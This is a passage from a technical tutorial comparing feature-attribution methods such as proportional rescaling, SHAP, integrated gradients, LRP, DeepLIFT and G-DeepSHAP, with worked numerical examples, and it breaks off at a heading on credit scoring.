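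Changing a feature's unit therefore changes the contributions. If we record flight 1's turnaround as 1 hour instead of 60 minutes, the turnaround's raw score falls from 18 to 0.3, and the contributions become 14.8 minutes for the previous delay and 0.2 for the turnaround. The prediction remains 15 minutes, because dividing by the range removes the unit from the distance.

### A theorem about complete and linear methods

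People often use a feature's contribution to judge what would happen if the feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies when this is justified. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the contribution the method would give to its function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients under mild conditions on the model.

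The theorem has two conditions when a user wants to know whether raising one feature slightly would raise or lower the output. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie nearby but outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

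Under these conditions, no test that relies only on the contributions can be guaranteed to beat random guessing. A test's lowest chance of being right across rising models and its lowest chance across falling models add up to at most 1. A coin toss already reaches 1, because it is right half the time in both cases.

For example, suppose two models have turnaround time as their only feature. Both predict a delay of 15 minutes for a turnaround of 60 minutes, and 12 minutes for the baseline turnaround of 90. By completeness, the turnaround's contribution is 3 minutes in both models. But near 60 minutes, one model's prediction might rise as the turnaround gets longer, while the other's falls. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this idea in their proof by showing that, whatever a model does near the input, they can change its behaviour elsewhere to give the contribution any value they like.

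The theorem concerns the worst case, so contributions may still be useful for particular models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output responded. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

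The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't guarantee a correct answer to the user's question. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which isn't quite right, since SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity.

### Does the theorem cover rescaling?

The theorem doesn't apply to Additive CBR, because the method isn't linear and its contributions sum to the whole prediction rather than to the difference from an average. Rescaling the contributions to sum to that difference would fix the second problem, except when the raw scores sum to zero, but the method still wouldn't be linear.

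We can show this with f = x₁² + x₂ and a baseline of zero. A complete and linear method must assign each feature its own term. At the input (2, 2), the contributions are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2. At (3, 3), they are 9 and 3, a ratio of 3. In Additive CBR, when two features have equal values, the ratio of their contributions is the ratio of their weights. The weights are the same for every input, so the ratio can't be 2 in one case and 3 in the other.

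The model fails the theorem's richness condition as well, because nearest-neighbour predictions move in jumps and can't follow a sloping line.

Rescaled contributions aren't more reliable just because the theorem doesn't cover them, and a similar argument counts against them directly. Additive CBR's contributions depend only on the flight's values, the weights and the prediction. Suppose two airlines have different records of past flights but the same weights, which is possible because feature importances don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the delay. For flight 1, both models predict 15 minutes, so both give contributions of 8.1 and 6.9. In the first airline's records, similar flights with a 90-minute turnaround left 5 minutes late, and in the second's they left 40 minutes late. Extending the turnaround would reduce the predicted delay at the first airline and increase it at the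 second, even though the contributions are the same.

An analyst can answer the question by changing the turnaround to 90 minutes and running the model again. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model. A question about one planned change to one flight needs a single run, but broader questions can take many. In one of their examples, testing whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs to detect a real response more than 90% of the time.

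### Infidelity and the optimal scaling factor

Checking contributions against several changes to the input is a stricter test than completeness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure of this kind called infidelity:

infidelity = average of [ (I₁Φ₁ + … + I_mΦ_m) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here, I is a random change to the input, and Φⱼ is the explanation's estimate of how much the output changes per unit of feature j. The first bracket is the predicted change in the output and the second is the actual change, so lower infidelity is better. If each change resets some features to a baseline, the predicted change is the sum of those features' contributions.

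Infidelity includes completeness as a special case. Yeh and colleagues show that if the only change resets every feature to the baseline at once, an explanation is optimal exactly when it is complete. A single scaling factor can always make the scores complete unless they sum to zero, but it usually can't fit several kinds of change at once.

Yeh and colleagues apply what they call optimal scaling to each explanation before they calculate its infidelity, so that methods with different overall sizes can compete fairly. The natural meaning of "optimal" here is the factor that makes infidelity as small as possible. If P is the predicted change before scaling and A is the actual change, minimising the average of (βP − A)² gives

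β = average of (P × A) / average of P²

If there is only one kind of change, this becomes A/P, the factor that makes the contributions complete. Additive CBR's factor equals A/P when that change sets every feature to zero and the model would predict zero for the resulting input.

We compare the two factors on f = ab, with the input (2, 3) and the baseline (1, 1). Resetting a to its baseline value reduces the output by 3, resetting b reduces it by 4, and resetting both reduces it by 5. Suppose the three resets are equally likely. In one set of raw scores, both features score 1, and in another, a scores 1 and b scores 0.

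| Raw scores | Factor | Contributions | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2.5 (complete) | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 1, 1 | 2.83 (optimal) | 2.83, 2.83 | 0.61 |
| 1, 0 | 5 (complete) | 5, 0 | 6.67 |
| 1, 0 | 4 (optimal) | 4, 0 | 6.00 |

Scaling by the optimal factor fits the three changes better on average, but the scores are no longer complete. More importantly, scaling can't fix poor scores. Both sets of scores can be complete, but the set that ignores b has about ten times the infidelity of the other, even after optimal scaling.

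Yeh and colleagues found similar differences between real methods. On images of handwritten digits, they measured infidelity by removing square patches. After optimal scaling, integrated gradients scored 1.88 and SHAP 1.20, although both methods are complete by design. An explanation optimised for square patches scored 0.46. The ranking therefore depends partly on which changes the researchers choose.

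They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. Each image combined a picture of a bird or a frog with a caption, and each network relied on only the picture or only the caption. Sixteen people guessed which from the explanations. They were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity and 53% of the time with integrated gradients. However, the test favoured the first explanation, because the researchers had built it by removing one half of the image at a time, and the caption always filled one half.

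## What happens to interactions between features?

An additive attribution has no entry for joint effects, so it always leaves something out when features interact. Rescaling can also lose information that other additive methods keep. Three small models illustrate the difference between these two losses. Each has two features, a and b, and returns 2 at the input (1, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). In each model, both features have a raw score of 1.

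| Model | Rescaled contributions of a and b | Shapley values of a and b | Output without a | Output without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = a + b | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 2ab | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 2a | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0 | 2 |

Removing a feature here means resetting it to its baseline value of 0.

A and B have the same Shapley values, although removing a halves A's output and reduces B's to zero. Other additive methods have the same problem. In both models a and b are interchangeable, so any complete method that treats them alike must split the 2 equally. Treating them differently wouldn't solve the problem in general, because two contributions can't represent three outputs that can vary independently (for a alone, b alone and both). With M features there are 2^M − 1 combinations besides the baseline, but only M contributions.

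Model C ignores b, so b's Shapley value is 0. Rescaling still gives b half of the output because it doesn't account for how the output changes when b changes.

If a model ignores b everywhere, b has an importance of zero and so a raw score of zero. But if the model ignores b only in some cases, b can still get a nonzero score in those cases. Suppose a model returns 2a when a third feature c is 0, and 2b when c is 1. If both situations are equally common and a and b have the same distribution, a reasonable global measure will give a and b equal weights. For a case with a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, rescaling value times weight then gives a, b and c contributions of 1, 1 and 0. But the model returns 2a when c is 0, so the Shapley values against a baseline of zeros are 2, 0 and 0.

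### Main effects and interaction terms

Any function of several features can be written as a sum, provided that the sum has terms for groups of features as well as for single ones:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

This is a functional decomposition. The constant f₀ is the output at the baseline. The main effect fᵢ is the change in the output when only feature i moves from its baseline value to its actual one. The interaction term fᵢⱼ is the change when i and j both move, minus their two main effects. The term for a larger group is likewise the change when all its features move, minus the terms for all smaller groups within it.

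At the input (1, 1), A has two main effects of 1 each and no interaction. B has no main effects and an interaction term of 2. C has a single main effect of 2.

The Shapley value divides each term equally among the features in it:

φᵢ = sum of f_S / |S| over all groups S that contain i

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, recommend this version to newcomers over the usual formula. In this version, A and B look alike because B's interaction term of 2 becomes 1 for each feature, and nothing in the list shows that the two 1s came from a shared term. It also reproduces the earlier result for f = ab at (2, 3) with a baseline of (1, 1). The main effects are 1 and 2 and the interaction term is 2, so the Shapley values are 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3.

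How much of a prediction counts as interaction depends on the baseline. Suppose a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and the baseline is the average over all cases. Then B can be rewritten as

2ab = ½ + (a − ½) + (b − ½) + 2(a − ½)(b − ½)

At (1, 1), each main effect is now ½ and the interaction term is ½, whereas the interaction term was the whole output with a baseline of (0, 0). In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out that effects can move between main effects and interactions without changing any prediction. They therefore restrict each interaction term to the variation that no smaller group of features can represent. When they applied this rule to trained models, some effects changed so much that they contradicted the original ones.

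The nearest-neighbour model of flight delays from the first section behaves like B for some flights. The baseline is a flight with a previous delay of 0.5 and a departure hour of 0.2, for which the model predicts 15 minutes. Raising only the previous delay to 0.63, or only the hour to 0.4, doesn't change the three nearest past flights. Raising both makes the past flight that left 40 minutes late one of the three, and the prediction rises to 23.3 minutes. Both main effects are zero and the interaction term is 8.3 minutes, so each feature's Shapley value is about 4.2. Additive CBR, which divides the whole 23.3 minutes, gives 20.1 to the previous delay and 3.2 to the hour.

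Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, saw the effect of such interactions in a nearest-neighbour classifier that predicts income from ten features. They plotted the Shapley value of age against age, and the points scattered widely because each value included shares of age's interactions with the person's other features. They then calculated n-Shapley values, which have separate terms for groups of up to n features, and the scatter shrank as n grew. At n = 10, where every interaction has its own term, the contribution of age depended on age alone.

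The full decomposition is too long to read, though, because the 42 features in the flight data form 861 pairs and about 4.4 trillion groups of all sizes.

### The order of the features

Some methods explain a prediction by starting from the average prediction, fixing the features one at a time at their values for the case, and reporting how much each step changes the average. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2019) show how much the order of the steps can matter when features interact. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and explained its prediction for a two-year-old boy travelling in second class. His predicted chance of survival was 96.4%, 55.6 percentage points above the average.

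| Feature | Sex, then class, then age | Sex, then age, then class | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex (male) | −19.0 | −19.0 | −9 |
| Ticket class (second) | −6.6 | +48.0 | +24 |
| Age (2) | +81.2 | +26.6 | +41 |

Second class counts against the boy in one sequence and strongly in his favour in the other, though both are correct calculations from the same forest. If class comes before age, the step compares male passengers in second class with male passengers in general, and most of those in second class were adults. If age comes first, the step compares a small boy in second class with small boys in general, most of whom travelled in third.

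Once sex is included, adding class alone changes the prediction by −6.6 points and adding age alone changes it by +26.6, for a total of 20.0. Adding both changes it by 74.6, so the interaction accounts for the other 54.6 points, nearly as much as the gap between the boy and the average passenger. SHAP avoids choosing an arbitrary order by averaging over all six, but a reader who sees +24 for second class can't tell that the effect changes sign with age.

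Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, looks for pairs of features whose joint effect differs greatly from the sum of their separate effects, and gives each such pair a single entry. To find out how often this happens, they explained 50 predictions from each of four models on 28 data sets, 5,600 in all. They report that about 71% of the explanations contain interactions, but their tables list at least one interaction in only 2,036 explanations, or 36%. The share was 51% for random forests, and 46%, 33% and 15% for boosted trees with depths of three, two and one.

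Each tree of depth one uses a single feature, so a sum of these trees is additive and the 15% needs explaining. Gosiewska and Biecek attribute it to correlated features. Another possible cause is that boosted classifiers usually convert their sum into a probability with a nonlinear function, which creates interactions on the probability scale.

### Shapley residuals

A warning attached to each Shapley value could tell the reader when it hides an interaction. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, propose one that follows from the geometry of the Shapley value. The calculation for a feature i has four steps:

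1. Draw every set of features as a corner of a cube (or of a square, if there are only two features). Join the sets that differ by one feature, and label each edge with the change in output from adding that feature.
2. Keep the labels on the edges where i is the feature being added, and set all other labels to zero.
3. Find values for the corners whose differences along the edges come as close as possible to these labels, in the sense of least squares. The difference between the corner with all the features and the empty corner is i's Shapley value.
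4. Subtract the fitted differences from the labels. What is left is the residual.

In model B, adding a changes the output by 0 if b is absent and by 2 if b is present. The closest fit has changes of 0.5 and 1.5 on those two edges, and −0.5 and 0.5 on the edges where b is added. The residual is therefore (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), with length 1. In A and C every residual is zero, because each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. The residuals distinguish A from B, but they don't help assess rescaled contributions, because they measure what the Shapley value leaves out. In C, the residuals are zero even though the rescaled contribution of b is wrong.

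Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the missing information matters a great deal. An admissions model computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 depending on the department. It admits applicants who score above zero. A woman applying to department 1 gets 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man applying there gets −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero, the woman's gender has a Shapley value of 0, because gender adds 1 when the department is unknown and subtracts 1 when it is known.

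Similar cancellations occur in models trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office was occupied from the light level and the hour. For a light reading of 320 at hour 10, the light level raised the predicted probability by 0.16 if the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 if the hour was known. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, −0.04, so without the residual the light level would look unimportant.

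Calculating the residuals requires the output for every set of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. A large residual doesn't identify which other features a feature interacts with, although residuals for groups can narrow it down. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether people make better decisions with residuals, and they warn that readers may misinterpret them.

### Interaction indices

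An interaction index names the partner by giving a number to each pair, and sometimes to larger groups. For two features, the pairwise index is the interaction term from the decomposition:

v(both) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither)

This is 2 for B and 0 for A and C. With more features, the result depends on which of the others are present, and the indices differ in how they combine these results. The Shapley interaction index takes a weighted average of them. *TT-FSI* (2026) describes Faithful Shapley Interaction as instead fitting a formula with terms for groups of features up to a chosen size, and using the terms of the best fit. If the model has no interactions among larger groups, this fit is exact.

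Two different interactions can have the same index. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares a model that returns 1 if either of two features is high with a model that returns 1 only if both are. Each feature is high half of the time. If both features are high in the first model, the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and either feature alone would have been enough for the model to return 1. If only the first feature is high in the second model, the index is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but here the low second feature has cancelled the effect of the first.

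Oh's remedy is to measure a feature's effect on its own, its effect when the other features are at their actual values, and the effect of those other features without it. Rules then turn these measurements into a label, such as "amplified", "redundant" (the others have much the same effect) or "gated" (the others block it). In tests on models with known structure, the signs and sizes of interaction values never distinguished redundant features from gated ones, but Oh's labels were right about 75% of the time for both kinds.

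### How much an additive fit explains

The measures above concern particular features or pairs. To judge the whole list of contributions, we can switch features on and off in many combinations and compare the model's output for each combination with the sum of the contributions of the features that are on. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared errors to the summed squared deviations of the outputs from their mean, so a perfect fit scores 100%.

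For the three models there are only four combinations, so the scores are easy to calculate:

| Model | Best additive fit | Shapley values | Rescaled contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = a + b | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B = 2ab | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| C = 2a | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The first column shows the loss that all additive attributions share, which is a third of the variation in B and nothing in A or C. The 50% for C is the further loss from rescaling. The Shapley values also fit B less well than an additive formula could, because they have to match the output exactly at the baseline and at the input, while the best additive fit, −½ + a + b, matches it at neither point.

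Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, used this score to compare additive and interaction-aware explanations of language and image models. They tested film reviews, two sets of questions about texts, and captioned images, using words, sentences or image patches as features, with 60 to 512 per input. For each input, they hid random sets of features and recorded the model's output. The additive explanation was a LASSO, a linear regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. ProxySPEX fitted boosted trees to the same outputs and extracted the most important interactions from the trees. About 200 terms preserved nearly all of the accuracy in the two tasks where they checked this.

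Both methods then predicted the outputs for 1,000 new random sets per input. ProxySPEX's fit was about 15% to 25% better on average. The LASSO stopped improving as the number of model runs grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving, so the gap came from the additive form and not from a shortage of data. In a second test, each method chose the features whose removal should change the output most. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output by over 20% more.

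Butler and colleagues left SHAP out because in tests in an earlier paper from the same group, *SPEX* (2025), it had an R² below zero, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The score was low partly because the tests used random sets, which hide about half of the features, whereas SHAP's regression gives the most weight to sets with nearly all or nearly none of them.

Enouen and Liu suggest a check that takes less work, which is to train an additive model on the same data and see whether it performs as well as the original. They tried this on three tasks.

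| Task and measure | Original network | Additive model | Additive model with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals (normalised squared error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree species (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bike rentals, the additive contributions mainly left out an interaction between the hour and whether the day is a working day, since commuters ride at different times from weekend cyclists. Adding a few interactions accounted for what was missing in both tabular tasks but not in the photographs.

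Enouen and Liu treat a large accuracy gap between the original model and the additive one as a reason to distrust SHAP, though they acknowledge that a better additive model might narrow it. A small gap is limited evidence that SHAP can be trusted, because two models can be equally accurate for different reasons, and the original may use interactions that don't improve its accuracy. Enouen and Liu also mention training the additive model to copy the original's predictions, which avoids this problem.

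### When a short list is enough

People may understand a simple explanation better than a more accurate one. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, found that explanations with interactions tended to match the original model more closely. In their user study, however, machine learning practitioners made better use of the additive explanations and could be overwhelmed by large decision trees. The study used global explanations, with one curve per feature, so it is weaker evidence for explaining a single prediction with a list of numbers.

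In one test on single cases, Oh replaced the features that an explanation ranked highest with values from other cases. On wine-quality data, this changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.155 with SHAP's ranking, 0.146 with his own method's ranking and 0.097 with a random ranking. An additive list was therefore good enough for deciding which features to look at first.

SHAP values were much less informative about how features act. Oh collected pairs of SHAP values that had the same sign and differed by at most 10%, from random forests on four data sets. Depending on the data set, 45% to 57% of the pairs had different labels for how the feature acted. For example, alcohol had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for two wines, but its effect was almost independent of the wine's other properties in one case and depended on them in the other. The exact percentages depend on Oh's thresholds,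 and he counted only features with a clear label.

A short additive list is enough to show how a stated rule divides a total, as when an insurer has to itemise a premium. It is also a reasonable guide to which features to examine more closely, as long as large effects don't cancel as they do in the admissions model. If the model is close to additive around the case, readers can also use the list to predict what removing a feature would do.

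A list of additive contributions can't answer questions about combinations, such as whether fixing one problem is enough or whether one feature can make up for another. In model B, a's contribution of 1 suggests that removing a would leave half of the output, but removing it leaves nothing. For such questions, *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) offers a compromise that keeps the list short. The method groups features so that they interact within groups but little across them, and gives each group one contribution. For B, the list would have a single entry of 2 for a and b together.

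These arguments for short lists don't automatically apply to rescaled lists. SHAP's ranking did well in Oh's test because SHAP runs the model with features replaced. In model C, rescaling ranks a and b equally, although removing b changes nothing.

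## When does proportional sharing follow the model's own computation?

If a model computes its prediction by adding up terms, dividing the prediction in proportion to those terms describes a step in the computation. Several explanation methods for neural networks work this way, applying the same formula as Additive CBR to sums inside the network.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds the products to a constant called the bias. It then passes the sum through a fixed function g:

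zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

zⱼ = Σ zᵢⱼ + bⱼ

xⱼ = g(zⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the term that input i adds to unit j, zⱼ is the unit's sum and xⱼ is its output. A common choice of g is the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed working backwards from the prediction. The output unit starts with a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit's relevance Rⱼ is then divided among its inputs in proportion to the terms in its sum:

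Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

An input that feeds several units gets a share of relevance from each, and its relevance is the sum of these shares. The process repeats until it reaches the features. Without biases, every step preserves the total relevance, so the features' relevances sum to the prediction. A bias in unit j absorbs the fraction bⱼ/zⱼ of that unit's relevance.

For example, suppose a network has two features, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and two rectifier units. Unit P computes 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 and unit Q computes 3x₁ − x₂ = 1. The output is P + 2Q = 6, so P has a relevance of 4 and Q a relevance of 2.

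| Unit | Relevance | Terms from x₁ and x₂ | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3, −2 | 6 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | | 8 | −2 |

While both units are active, the network outputs 2x₁ + x₂ + 2(3x₁ − x₂), which simplifies to 8x₁ − x₂. At (1, 2), the two terms are 8 and −2, the same as the relevances. In networks of rectifiers without biases, the basic rule always gives the same result as gradient times input, which multiplies the output's slope in each feature by the feature's value. The formula changes if a unit switches off, as Q does here if x₁ stays at 1 and x₂ rises above 3.

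The basic rule doesn't require a particular g. Bach and colleagues state the condition as

xⱼ = gⱼ( Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ) )

meaning that the unit's output must be some function of a sum with one term per input. Once the unit's relevance is known, the shares depend only on the terms.

Bach and colleagues give their own example of misleading shares that still add up to the total. A linear classifier sums one term per feature, and the terms can be positive or negative. If we divide its output in proportion to the terms' absolute values, every share has the same sign as the output, so a feature that lowered the score of a positive prediction appears to have raised it. Additive CBR has the same fault when it gives a long turnaround a positive contribution to a delay.

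### When the sum is close to zero

Like Additive CBR, the basic rule divides by a sum that can be close to zero. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and terms of 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01 and the shares are 600 and −598. This can't happen when a rectifier's relevance is its output times a moderate factor, because the output shrinks along with the sum. But a sigmoid unit returns 0.5 when its sum is zero, so its relevance can be substantial even when the sum is close to zero.

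Bach and colleagues' remedy is to move the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ ≥ 0

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ − ε) × Rⱼ if zⱼ < 0

With ε = 0.1, the shares in the example shrink to about 54.5 and −54.4. They now sum to 0.18, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 1.82. The contributions are a reasonable size, but completeness no longer holds.

A second remedy loses no relevance to the stabiliser. It divides the relevance separately among the positive terms and among the negative terms, using multipliers α and β that sum to 1. With α = 2 and β = −1, the example's shares are 4 and −2, which sum to 2. However, the analyst chooses α and β, and different values would change the balance between positive and negative shares.

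### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT applies proportional sharing to changes from a baseline. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) run the network on both the input and a reference input, and record the difference in each unit's activation as Δ. They require completeness, which they call summation-to-delta.

DeepLIFT has one rule for each half of a unit's calculation. Under the linear rule, an input contributes its weight times its change, wᵢΔxᵢ, to the change in the sum, Δz. The rescale rule then multiplies all these contributions by the ratio of the change in the unit's output to the change in its sum:

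Cᵢ = wᵢΔxᵢ × (Δy / Δz)

The ratio Δy/Δz is the function's average slope between the reference value of z and its actual value. As in the chain rule from calculus, DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the weights along each path through the network, then sums the products over all paths. When Δz is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the function's derivative instead, which the ratio approaches as Δz shrinks.

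Measuring changes solves two problems with gradient times input. One is that features get zero contribution wherever the function is flat. For example, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) equals 1 at (1, 1), but its slope there is zero because the function levels off once the sum reaches 1. Gradient times input therefore gives both features zero. Under the rescale rule with a reference of (0, 0), the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and each feature contributes 1/2.

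Biases cause the other problem. A rectifier with a bias of −10 returns 0.1 when its input is 10.1. Gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias, although both contributions drop to zero as soon as the input falls below 10. The rescale rule assigns 0.1 to the input, because the bias is the same in both runs and cancels in the difference.

The rule can still give no credit to an input that matters. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), it assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, as integrated gradients did, while the Shapley values are 1/2 each. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed another rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. It separates a unit's positive and negative terms into two groups and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which the groups can be added.

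Suppose the network computes the minimum as x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. The rectifier's terms are then 1 and −3. If the positive term is added first, it raises the rectifier's output to 1, and the negative term lowers it back to 0. If the negative term is added first, neither term changes the output. Averaged over the two orders, the effects are 1/2 and −1/2. The network subtracts the rectifier's output from x₁, so the first feature gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 and the second gets 0 − (−1/2) = 1/2, which match the Shapley values.

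### The sum that Additive CBR uses

Additive CBR's formula is identical to the basic rule for a single unit without a bias, with the raw scores (value times weight) as the terms zᵢⱼ and the predicted delay as the relevance Rⱼ. For this to satisfy Bach and colleagues' condition with these terms, the predicted delay would have to be some function of the weighted sum. Two flights with the same weighted sum would always get the same prediction. The nearest-neighbour model doesn't work like that, as we can see with the four past flights and the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the first example:

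| Previous delay | Hour | Weighted sum | Nearest flights | Prediction (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0.4 | 0.584 | A, B, D | 23.3 |
| 0.48 | 1.0 | 0.584 | A, B, C | 15 |

No function can map 0.584 to both 23.3 and 15, so no choice of g can make the raw scores summands of the prediction.

The model computes sums only in its distances and its average. For the original new flight, at 0.5 and 0.4, the previous delay contributes 0.08 to the distance to C and the hour contributes 0.04. The prediction of 15 minutes is the sum of 4 minutes from A, 6 from B and 5 from C. Proportional sharing could legitimately explain why C was close, or how much each past flight added to the prediction, but neither sum assigns minutes of delay to features.

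### Chains of models

The rescale rule can also connect separate models when one model's output is another's input. For example, a bank may predict whether an applicant will repay a loan partly from a credit score that another company's model produced. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) introduced G-DeepSHAP, a method that uses a generalized rescale rule for such chains.

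Suppose the chain consists of models h₁ to hₖ, applied in that order, and fᵢ is the combined output of the first i models. The method compares an input x with a baseline x′ and works backwards from the last model:

ψᵏ = φ̂(hₖ)

ψⁱ = φ̂(hᵢ) [ ψⁱ⁺¹ ⊘ (fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)) ]

The superscripts are labels, not powers. φ̂(hᵢ) is a table of contributions for model i on its own, with a row for each input and a column for each output. ψⁱ lists how much each of model i's inputs contributes to the final prediction, so ψ¹ holds the contributions of the original features. The symbol ⊘ means entry-by-entry division, with any division by zero set to zero.

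The rule divides each intermediate output's contribution to the final prediction among that output's inputs, in proportion to how much each input changed the output. Chen and colleagues calculate the contributions with DeepLIFT for neural networks, an exact Shapley method for decision trees, and the weight times the change in the input for linear models.

The proof of completeness follows the same steps. Each column of φ̂(hᵢ) sums to the change in one intermediate output. Dividing the column by that change gives fractions that sum to 1, so multiplying them by the output's contribution divides the whole contribution among the stage's inputs. If the contributions at one stage sum to the change in the final prediction, so do those at the stage before it. The contributions at the last stage sum to this change by assumption, so by induction the feature contributions do too.

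The convention for division by zero preserves the total if an unchanged intermediate output has a contribution of zero, which the Shapley value guarantees. But the convention can miss feature effects that cancel each other. For (a − b)³ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), a − b is zero at both points, so the rule gives both features zero, although their Shapley values are 1 and −1.

In a preprint of the same title, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) prove that the rule gives exact Shapley values when every model in the chain is linear. If model i multiplies its inputs by a matrix Bⁱ, each denominator cancels the change calculated at the previous stage, leaving

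φ = Bᵏ … B²B¹(x − x′)

where the product is the weight of each feature in the whole chain, and each weight multiplies the change in its own feature. The cancellation requires the intermediate changes to be nonzero. For 2(a − b) at (1, 1), computed in two stages, the exact values are 2 and −2, but the zero convention gives 0 and 0.

Small intermediate changes are more dangerous when a later model has jumps, as decision trees do. Suppose the first model computes u = a − b and the second returns 10 if u exceeds 0.005 and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0.99), u is 0.01 and the output is 10. The contributions to u are 1 and −0.99. The generalized rule multiplies them by 10/0.01 to get 1,000 and −990, whereas the Shapley values are 10 and 0.

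G-DeepSHAP repeats the calculation for many baselines and averages the results. This reduces the effect of an unusual baseline and helps with features that happen to equal the baseline. When Chen and colleagues used an all-black image as the baseline for pictures of black objects, the dark pixels got little credit. Averaging over 1,000 training images as baselines gave those pixels much more.

### How the result differs from the Shapley value

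For a nonlinear chain, the generalized rule only approximates the Shapley value, even when no change is close to zero. For example, f = (2a + b)³ rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 27 at (1, 1). The inner sum rises from 0 to 3, with a contributing 2 and b contributing 1. The scaling factor is therefore 27/3 = 9, and the contributions of a and b are 18 and 9.

The Shapley values come from the two orders:

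| Order | Outputs along the way | Effect of a | Effect of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first, then b | 0, 8, 27 | 8 | 19 |
| b first, then a | 0, 1, 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Average | | 17 | 10 |

Both results add up to 27. The main effects are 8 for a and 1 for b, which leaves an interaction of 18. The Shapley value gives each feature half of the interaction, while the rescale rule gives 10 of it to a and 8 to b.

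Integrated gradients also gives 18 and 9, though, so the rescale rule's answer isn't arbitrary. The two methods agree because a always accounts for two thirds of the change in the sum along a straight line from the baseline. They agree in the same way for any smooth function of a single weighted sum. In such a model, the raw scores are the amounts each feature added to the sum, and the scaling factor is the average change in the output per unit change in the sum.

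The example also shows how the generalized rule can violate implementation invariance, the axiom that two models with the same output for every input must have the same contributions. We get 17 and 10 if we treat (2a + b)³ as one model and calculate its Shapley values exactly, but 18 and 9 if we treat it as a sum followed by a cube. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to satisfy implementation invariance or other axioms that exact methods satisfy.

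They accept this bias in exchange for speed. They suggest using the method to debug models or to find scientific leads to investigate. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend running an exact method to completion or using an interpretable model, where either is feasible.

### A credit-scoring pipeline

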